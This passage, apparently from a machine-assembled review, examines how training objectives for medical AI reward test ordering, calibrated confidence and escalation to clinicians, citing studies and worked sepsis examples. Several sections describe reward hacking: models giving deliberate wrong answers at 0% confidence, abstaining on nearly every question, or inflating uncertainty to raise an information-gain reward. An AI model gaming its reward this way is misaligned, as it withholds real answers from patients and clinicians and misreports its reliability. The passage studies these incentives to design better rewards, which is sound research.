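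Now suppose developers score the system only on whether its answer, "sepsis" or "no sepsis", is correct. Without the test, "no sepsis" is right 90% of the time. A positive result raises the chance of sepsis only to 33%, so "no sepsis" is still the more likely answer, and the system will be right 90% of the time with or without the test. A system penalized even slightly for ordering the test will therefore learn never to order it. If the system answered "sepsis" after every positive result, as good treatment requires, its accuracy would fall to 81%, even though the expected harm would fall by more than half.

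The score fails because it treats a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad. If a missed case has a harm of 100 and a needless treatment has a harm of 20, treatment is the better choice once the chance of sepsis exceeds 20/120, or about 17%. An accuracy score moves that threshold to 50%. Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue more generally in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* that a better probability estimate can be clinically irrelevant if it leaves the patient on the same side of the threshold.

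Developers can repair the score by weighting each error by its harm, but somebody has to supply the weights. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) explains how to derive them from a treatment threshold. If doctors would treat heart attack patients aggressively once the risk of death within 30 days exceeds 2%, they implicitly count the benefit of treating one patient who would die as equal to the harm of 49 needless treatments. Doctors would probably find it easier to say when they would treat than to put a number on each harm.

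Sengupta and Panda doubt that such numbers are reliable enough to optimise. Patients' preferences are hard to measure, and small changes in an estimate can reverse a recommendation. This objection applies to the worked example, where halving the harm of a missed case to 50 cuts the value of the test from 5.4 to 0.9. Sengupta and Panda prefer rules that work even when estimates are uncertain, such as acting at once on a danger sign. But a designer who scores accuracy also chooses weights, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, which is hard to defend for sepsis.

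### Charging for tests and scoring the decision

One way to train a system to gather evidence is to score its final decision and subtract the cost of everything it ordered:

$$R=D(a,y)-\sum_k c(t_k),$$

where $D$ scores the final action and $c(t_k)$ is the cost of the $k$-th test. Nobody has to calculate the value of information. The system orders the test for some patients and not for others, and the training algorithm reinforces whichever habit leads to the higher total. If $D$ is the harm with a minus sign in front, testing earns $-4.6-c$ on average and not testing earns $-10$, so the system should learn to test whenever $c$ is below 5.4.

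This objective is outcome-based, but it also subtracts a penalty for each test. To use it, developers need the true diagnosis of every training patient, a result for any test the system might order, and penalties on the same scale as the score for the decision. The system stops early if the penalties are too high, and has no reason to leave out a useless test if they are zero. Each case also produces only one total score, so when the system orders two useful tests and three useless ones, the algorithm needs many cases to work out which tests helped.

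### Rewarding the expected gain in information

Developers can instead score each test at the moment the system orders it, by how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The expected information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the probability of each result. In the example, the entropy is 0.469 bits before the test, 0.918 after a positive result and 0.104 after a negative one. The weighted average is 0.324, so the expected information gain is 0.145 bits. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) uses this quantity to choose tests, with an adjustable weight that trades it off against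 their cost.

The score is process-based in the strict sense, because an evaluator can calculate it before anyone knows the test result or the true diagnosis. But it requires good estimates of how likely each disease and each test result is. If those estimates come from the system being trained, it might raise its score by overstating its uncertainty before a test.

The reward should also use the average drop in uncertainty across the possible results. A positive result nearly doubles the entropy in the example, so a system rewarded for the actual drop would be penalized for discovering that a patient may have sepsis.

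A more basic problem is that a test can provide information without improving the decision. Suppose needless treatment did only 1 unit of harm. Doctors should then treat everyone, even patients with a negative result, so the value of the test would be zero, even though its information gain would still be 0.145 bits. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment made a similar mistake when they approved of a test that could not affect the treatment.

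*ProMed* (2025), a method for training medical chatbots to ask questions, is designed to reward important information more than trivia. It splits what the chatbot learns into single facts and weights each fact by its Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that fact to every possible set of the others. This should discourage trivial questions, but the weights are only as good as the measure of improvement used to calculate them. A measure based on getting the diagnosis right would again ignore the stakes.

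Scoring one test at a time can also undervalue tests that work together. If a missed case did 35 units of harm, a single positive result would not justify treatment, so one test would be worth nothing. Two positive results from tests with independent errors would raise the chance of sepsis to 69%, and ordering the pair would be worth about 2.1 units. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026), a system that chooses among tests and scans, commits to a diagnosis when no remaining test has a positive expected value. This rule stops too early if the estimates cover only the next test. Farquhar and colleagues' proposal to score each action on its own has the same problem unless the overseer credits the first test for making the second one useful.

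### Letting models ask

Early experiments let language models gather evidence but didn't train them to do it. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. One model, the expert, saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, but could question a second model, which played the patient and answered from the full record. The study used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 families, which are now old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

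Giving the models the option to ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, relative to answering straight away from the same limited information. GPT-3.5, for example, dropped from 45.6% to 42.2%, compared with 55.8% when it was given the whole record. In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for things the record did not contain. Li and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points by deleting repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph, so the questions had produced useful information that the model failed to use.

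The best remedy was a separate step in which the model explained what information it still lacked and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It kept asking questions until the rating, averaged over three attempts, was high enough. This gave a relative improvement in accuracy of 22.3% over the version that only had the option to ask, and closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between limited and full information. Deciding when to stop asking seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, uses MediQ to study the quality of the questions. It replaces only the part that writes them and keeps the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer.

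Microsoft's benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), is much harder and adds a price for each test. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives one final diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model with access to the case file supplies the answers. Another model counts the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

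| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | about $2,400 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests that would tell the leading diagnoses apart, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the panel's work. In the budgeted version, the panel can also cancel tests after seeing their estimated price. This version cost less than a third as much as the same model working alone and was no less accurate. In one case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether the patient had drunk hand sanitizer, which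 he had, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

Nobody trained MAI-DxO on these scores, so the result shows that a capable model can weigh the value of a test when instructed to, but not that a reward would teach it to. The comparison is also harsh on the physicians, who were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues. An updated study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal cases and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments. According to 박's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, physicians scored 22% on the journal cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. They scored 47% on the emergency cases. Access to references therefore explains some of the original gap, but most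 of it remains.

### Training agents to choose tests

The simplest training experiment uses the price-list objective almost exactly as written above. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,400 patients who had appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases. The system earned a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Adding a charge for each test reduced the average cost per patient from $1,427.85 to $1,295.61, and mean accuracy across the four diseases fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. A model that received every available result, at $3,792.79 per patient, reached 92.8%, so the trained system was missing useful evidence even before the charge was added.

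In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a reward for the choice of tests. Their agent, DiagAgent, earned one point for the correct diagnosis, up to half a point for ordering the tests on a reference list, and a small bonus for finishing in time. A language model had compiled each list from the tests that doctors ordered for the patient, keeping those most informative about the final diagnosis. Because the list reflects hindsight, an agent loses points for ordering a sensible test that turns out to be uninformative. It also loses points for ordering a useful test that the doctors missed.

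The reward for tests changed the agent's behaviour more than its accuracy, and most of the improvement in accuracy came from the outcome-based reward. Qiu and colleagues trained three base models with and without the reward for tests and tested each on 750 cases. The smallest model reached 36.1% accuracy after brief training on example conversations, and rewarding only correct diagnoses raised this to 60.4%. Adding the reward for tests raised accuracy to 61.5% and increased the agent's overlap with the reference list from 32.8 to 43.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. It raised the other two models' accuracy by 0.8 and 4.4 percentage points, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlap for all three models.

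Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, avoid reference lists by estimating what each test contributes. During training, they find the points where the model hesitates between actions. They try several actions at each point, let the model continue every attempt to a diagnosis, and score the attempt as

$$U=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\lambda_1 N_{\text{tests}}-\lambda_2\,\text{price}-\lambda_3 N_{\text{unavailable}},$$

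where the last term counts requests for tests that are not in the patient's record. The chosen action earns its average score minus the average over all the actions tried. Peng and colleagues call this a process reward. Like the grader that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers, though, it scores steps by how things turned out, and it needs the true diagnosis.

They trained a small model on 23,377 hospital cases and tested it on 750 others.

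| Training | Correct | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| With credit for tests and all three charges | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| Without the charge per test | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| Without the charge for price | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| Without the charge for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.85 | $62.50 |

The full method was more accurate and cheaper than training on the diagnosis alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting individual tests, because the model trained on the diagnosis alone also was not penalized for the cost of its tests. Peng and colleagues also add the credits for individual tests into one total per case before the training algorithm uses them, so good and bad tests in the same case are reinforced equally. The result is therefore good evidence that the full method works, but weaker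 evidence that crediting individual tests helped.

The other rows show how closely the model's choices followed the penalties in its objective. When the objective penalized the number of tests but not their price, the model ordered about as few tests as before but chose ones that cost more than twice as much in total.

Three physicians also rated 300 of the intermediate decisions without knowing which system had made them. They gave the trained model 4.7 out of 5 for how much its decisions advanced the diagnosis, and the next best system 4.0. These ratings are a direct check on the process, but the physicians did not rate the model trained only on correct diagnoses.

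A price that suits one hospital may be wrong for another. On 952 cases from a different hospital, Peng and colleagues' model diagnosed 30.1% correctly at $16.58 per case, while the larger version of DiagAgent diagnosed 34.2% correctly at $263.17. Peng and colleagues consider the cheaper result the better trade-off. Each additional correct diagnosis from DiagAgent cost about $6,000, which would be too much for a mild illness but well worth paying for sepsis. The objective treats the two alike because it gives every correct diagnosis one point.

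### Patients made from records

All of these experiments replace the patient with a record or a simulation, and none of them can show what a test would have found if no doctor ordered it. The researchers either refuse a request for such a test or invent a result.

Refusing requests for tests that are missing from the record limits the system to tests the doctors chose. *EvoClinician* (2026), which comes with its own benchmark, returns an empty response to such a request. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' simulation tells the system to choose something else, and they acknowledge that it can therefore only learn to skip tests within the doctors' own protocols. Peng and colleagues also penalize the request. They describe such tests as clinically infeasible, but a test may also be missing because nobody suspected the disease. The penalty would then teach the system not to request a lactate test for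 the patients Prasad and colleagues worry about, who look safe because no one has tested them.

Nori and colleagues first had their gatekeeper reply "Not Available" too. They found that this reply revealed which requests were not part of the original case, so they had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as possible problems and agreed that none revealed the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues' simulator, a language model trained on hospital records, also invents results. Three physicians judged 95 of 100 simulated sets of results coherent by majority vote.

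Real tests are sometimes misleading, so coherence is not quite the right standard. Both simulators have access to the final diagnosis when they produce a result. If the results always fitted the diagnosis, the test in the worked example would seem to be worth 10 units instead of 5.4, and a system trained on such results would rely on it too much. This may partly explain why the larger version of DiagAgent reached 62.7% in its own simulator but 41.3% when Peng and colleagues tested it on recorded results from the same hospital database. The cases, the available tests and the grading may also have differed.

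A benchmark also needs patients without the disease to show whether a system tests or treats too much. Every patient in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' data had one of the four diseases. None of Microsoft's journal cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 patients have no sepsis, and most of the harm that remains after testing comes from treating 180 of them needlessly. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to measure unnecessary testing and treatment.

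## How can an objective reward an accurate statement of uncertainty?

After gathering its evidence, a system should state how likely its conclusion is to be right. An objective can reward accurate probabilities by comparing them with what turned out to be true, and under some scores a system always does best by stating the actual probability. But when developers add such a score to a reward for correct answers, some combinations reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt.

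### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam on which students lose nothing by guessing. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If two models know the same things but only one admits when it is unsure, the other will score higher on average.

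Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details. They also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Such errors also come from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate a large body of text, because some facts appear in that text too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that it often doesn't because of how answers are graded.

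They propose keeping the existing tests but charging for mistakes, and stating the charge in the instructions. For a confidence target $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A mistake costs one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%. This removes the incentive to guess, but the answer reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the target. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics needs the probability itself, because the threshold for treatment differs between patients.

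### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions by stated confidence into groups, usually ten, and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that proved correct. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.30.

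Calibration alone is a poor objective. If 10% of patients have sepsis, a system can be perfectly calibrated by estimating a 10% risk for every patient without looking at their records.

Proper scoring rules are better because they also reward a system for telling patients apart. The best known is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting. If $q$ is the stated probability and $c$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(q-c)^2$, and lower is better. When the event's actual probability is $p$, the average score is

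$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ penalizes misstating the probability and is zero only when $q=p$. The term $p(1-p)$ penalizes the remaining uncertainty and shrinks as evidence moves $p$ towards 0 or 1.

The Brier score can therefore reward a useful test even when the test doesn't improve accuracy. In the earlier example, a system was right 90% of the time with or without the sepsis test. Giving every patient a 10% risk produces an average Brier score of 0.090. After the test, the system can assign a 33% risk to the 270 patients in every thousand who test positive and a 1.4% risk to the other 730, which lowers the average to 0.070. Training on this score favors ordering the test if the penalty for ordering it is less than 0.02.

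Proper scores still depend on outcomes, and they need many cases. If a patient's actual risk is 8%, stating 1% raises the average Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.079, although a doctor might treat the two figures very differently. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It penalizes the same understatement more heavily, with the average rising from 0.28 to 0.38, and its penalty for being nearly certain and wrong has no upper limit. This severity causes problems when developers also reward correct answers, even though it looks attractive in medicine.

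### Combining correctness with confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In other words, the model earns a point for being correct and loses its Brier score.

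Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30% confidence, the reward is $1-0.7^2=0.51$ when the answer is right and $-0.3^2=-0.09$ when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 100%, the reward is 1 when the answer is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, for an average of $-0.4$. The model could also give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. Giving its best answer with an accurate confidence has the highest average reward of the three, but that depends on the details of the reward.

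| Reward | Best answer, stating 30% | Best answer, stating 100% | Deliberate error, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score, nothing for correctness | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | −0.31 | unlimited loss | 0 |

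With RLCR, a model that states its actual chance of being right earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any proper score with a limited penalty, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score has no such limit. With it, the average reward for an accurate confidence is

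$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 65%. A model can then earn more by giving a nonsense answer to every question in that range.

RLCR is closely related to the exam that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a model took the exam once for every possible confidence target $t$, and answered only when its stated confidence exceeded the target, the sum of its marks, each weighted by $2(1-t)$, would exactly equal the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that other weights produce a family of rewards under which a model never gains from deliberate errors.

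### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA. Answering each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

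| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets worse than before training, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument. On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by being right 63% of the time and stating 100% confidence on every question. The paper's plots show that nearly all of the trained model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%.

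That comparison is a weak test, because the researchers had not trained this model to state a confidence and only asked for one after it had answered. A stronger baseline is the separate confidence model, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It achieved most of the same improvement on HotpotQA, so developers can get fairly good probabilities without changing the reward. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58.

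Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of uncertainty. Telling the RLCR model to skip the discussion raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Telling the model trained only on correctness to include one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results on unfamiliar material are much less reassuring. A calibration error of 0.21 means that stated confidence typically differed from the actual success rate by about 21 percentage points, and the model could still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. The improvement also varied by model. RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. A hospital would need to check calibration on its own patients before relying on the model's stated confidence.

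### Rewards that pay for giving up

Damani and colleagues looked for the deliberate errors that the logarithmic score is expected to encourage. They first used a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was zero. Trained with RLCR, it continued to make predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of making deliberate errors.

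Tan and colleagues did find models giving up on realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), an even smaller model, with a range of rewards on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. They labelled questions in the version with missing paragraphs as easy, medium or hard.

| Reward | Correct, easy | Correct, medium | Correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
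| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the Brier score, nothing for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier penalty is doubled, giving up brings a higher expected reward than answering if the chance of being right is below 50%. As expected, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on harder questions, and it fell further with the logarithmic score, where the threshold is 65%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%.

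Rewarding a model for giving up doesn't always make it give up. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero on one mathematics dataset, DeepMath-103K, but had almost no effect on the other, BigMath. Even on BigMath's hard questions, the model was right 31.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% after training on correctness alone. Training can reinforce only responses the model produces, and the model may have given up too rarely on those questions for training to reinforce doing so.

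Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good results. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%, so a reward can evidently interfere with learning in other ways. RLCR was more accurate on those questions, at 51%.

Developers can guard against rewarding bad answers by giving the Brier score no more weight than correctness, or by giving the logarithmic score a small weight and keeping stated confidences slightly away from 0% and 100%. They can also use the confidence score to train only the part of the output that deals with confidence, so that the score cannot reinforce a bad answer. Damani and colleagues tried this on the model they had already trained for correctness, which kept an accuracy of 62.0% and reached a calibration error of 0.08.

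Answering "Unknown" could be useful in a hospital if a doctor then took over the case. But these rewards score "Unknown" the same as a wrong answer, and a model that abstains whenever its chance of being right is below 50% withholds many answers that would have been right. Developers who want a system to abstain need to decide separately how much to reward abstaining.

Some safe rewards penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others do the reverse, so a designer can choose which mistake to discourage more. The models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less, and training on correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The designer of a sepsis model might therefore be tempted to build the harm of a missed case into training as well.

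### Where to apply the costs of error

Building the costs of error into training can make a model worse even when those costs are correct. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared it with training a model to give accurate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can multiply the training penalty on images with pneumonia by 99. Alternatively, they can train the model with an ordinary proper score and convert its probability $q$ into a weighted output,

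$$\frac{99q}{99q+(1-q)}.$$

A 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50%, a 10% chance becomes 92% and a 50% chance becomes 99%. The output is no longer a probability of pneumonia, but it shows which decision is better given how bad each kind of error would be. If the output is above 50%, the system should act as if the patient has pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues tried both approaches on two types of neural network, one that identifies diseases in chest X-rays and one that sorts small everyday images into categories. In each test they made one category 99 times as important as the others, trained five models with each approach, and judged all of them by the weighted penalty.

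| Category given extra weight | Reduction in weighted penalty from applying costs afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% |
| Lung infiltration | 1.4% |
| Cats (10 image categories) | 27.3% |
| Maple trees (100 image categories) | 15.4% |

Applying the costs afterwards worked better in every case, even though the models with costs built in had trained on the same penalty that the researchers used to judge them. For every condition except lung infiltration, the worst of the five models with costs applied afterwards beat the best of the five with costs built in. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score for weighted correct classifications improved by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for enlarged hearts or lung infiltration.

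Autor and colleagues' explanation is that training has to teach a model both to detect more in an image and to choose well given what it can detect. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning to detect more. With a weight of 99, the best output is close to 100% unless the chance of pneumonia is very low. Learning that a patient's chance of pneumonia is 50% rather than 10% raises the best output only from 92% to 99%, so the model gains little from learning to tell such patients apart. The experiments fit this account but don't test the mechanism directly.

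The relative harms of different errors still have to be taken into account at some stage. When Autor and colleagues trained models without weights and left the probabilities unadjusted, these did worse on the weighted measures than models with the harms built in. The study also weighted one kind of error far more heavily than the other, whereas in the sepsis example a missed case was only five times as bad as a needless treatment. The study's tasks each involved a single decision, but a system that orders tests has to know the harms before it can judge which tests are worth having. The finding therefore supports separating the estimate of risk from the decision to treat, but it provides little evidence about how to train a system to gather evidence.

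Separating a model's probabilities from the threshold for acting on them also lets two hospitals that disagree about when to give antibiotics use the same probabilities. Each hospital sets its own threshold, and neither has to retrain the model when its policy changes.

### How often current models guess

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know something. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Its main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, which matches Kalai and colleagues' exam with a confidence target of 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported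 that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions declined}}.$$

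Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered another 9%, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second for accuracy in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had hallucination rates of only 4%.

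A model can guess less without knowing more. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. The rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, because it leaves out correct answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to all the questions it declines or only partly answers, its rate would rise from about 57% to 100%, although it would make no more mistakes. A model can also reach a rate of zero by declining every question. The net score avoids both problems, but it counts a wrong answer about a drug dose and a wrong answer about a film as equally bad. Neither measure uses probabilities stated by the model, so a low hallucination rate is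 no evidence that events the model calls 8% likely happen about 8% of the time.

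## How can an objective reward handing a case to a human?

Escalating a case makes sense when a human would probably handle it better, by enough to justify the time it takes. Developers can turn this into a score fairly easily if they know how often the system and the human are right. Using the score is harder, because training a model on it can teach the model to refuse every question, and clinicians who receive a case from an AI system do not always handle it as they would have without the system.

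### When to answer and when to escalate

Kalai and colleagues calculate their exam's penalty for a mistake from a confidence target. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, gives the confidence threshold for a chosen penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses $L$ points and abstaining earns nothing, then an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p-L(1-p)$ on average. The system should therefore answer only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$, which is 80% when a mistake loses 4 points.

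Chow's rule treats abstaining as the end of the matter, but a patient still needs a decision. Suppose a doctor who takes over the case is right with probability $h$, and each referral costs $c$ points in time and delay. Escalating then earns $h-L(1-h)-c$, and the system should answer only if

$$p>h-\frac{c}{1+L}.$$

If $L=4$, the doctor is right 95% of the time and each referral carries a penalty of 0.25 points, escalating earns 0.5 points on average, so the system should escalate whenever its confidence is below 90%. If overload cuts the doctor's accuracy to 85%, escalating earns nothing on average and the threshold falls to 80%. A system that kept the old threshold would keep sending the doctor cases it could handle better itself, adding to the overload.

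The formula also shows that high stakes alone don't justify escalation. If the penalty for a mistake rises from 4 points to 99, Chow's threshold rises from 80% to 99%. The threshold for escalating to the doctor who is right 95% of the time rises only from 90% to 94.75%, because the doctor's mistakes would carry the higher penalty too.

A doctor's accuracy also varies from case to case. A system that is 85% sure should keep a case that doctors get right only 70% of the time, while a system that is 93% sure should pass on a case that they get right 99% of the time. Methods for "learning to defer" handle this by training the system to decide who should take each case. In their general form, they maximise

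$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,S_{\text{system}}(x)+r(x)\,\big(S_{\text{human}}(x)-c\big)\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if the system escalates case $x$ and 0 if it decides alone, and each $S$ is the score for that decision-maker's answer. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which aimed to make the human and the system more accurate and fairer as a pair. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated the system's predictions and its choice of when to defer as a single learning problem. Developers need records of what humans decided on similar cases, as well as the correct answers, so this objective is still outcome-based.

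All of these rules depend on the system being less accurate when it is less confident. Doku points out that raising a confidence threshold improves the remaining decisions only if the cases it removes are the less accurate ones. This tends to hold when the system is unsure because it has little data, but it can fail when circumstances have changed. Doku trained a system on older film ratings and tested it on newer ones. Measuring confidence by the number of past observations worked no better than abstaining at random. Measures that accounted for recency or for disagreement between several models did better but did not fully solve the problem. After a hospital changes its testing policy, a sepsis model could likewise be confident but wrong because it had seen thousands of similar patients under the old policy.

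### How a model learns to refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to teach a model when to abstain can lead it to abstain even on questions it could answer almost perfectly. This method lets the model choose between answering and abstaining during training, and rewards it according to Chow's rule.

Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. If a mistake loses 4 points, answering earns 0.75 points on average on an easy question and loses 2.5 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.375 points over the whole set. A model that starts out answering everything averages −0.875. It can improve either by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart or by answering less often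 in general. Because the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, the heavy losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

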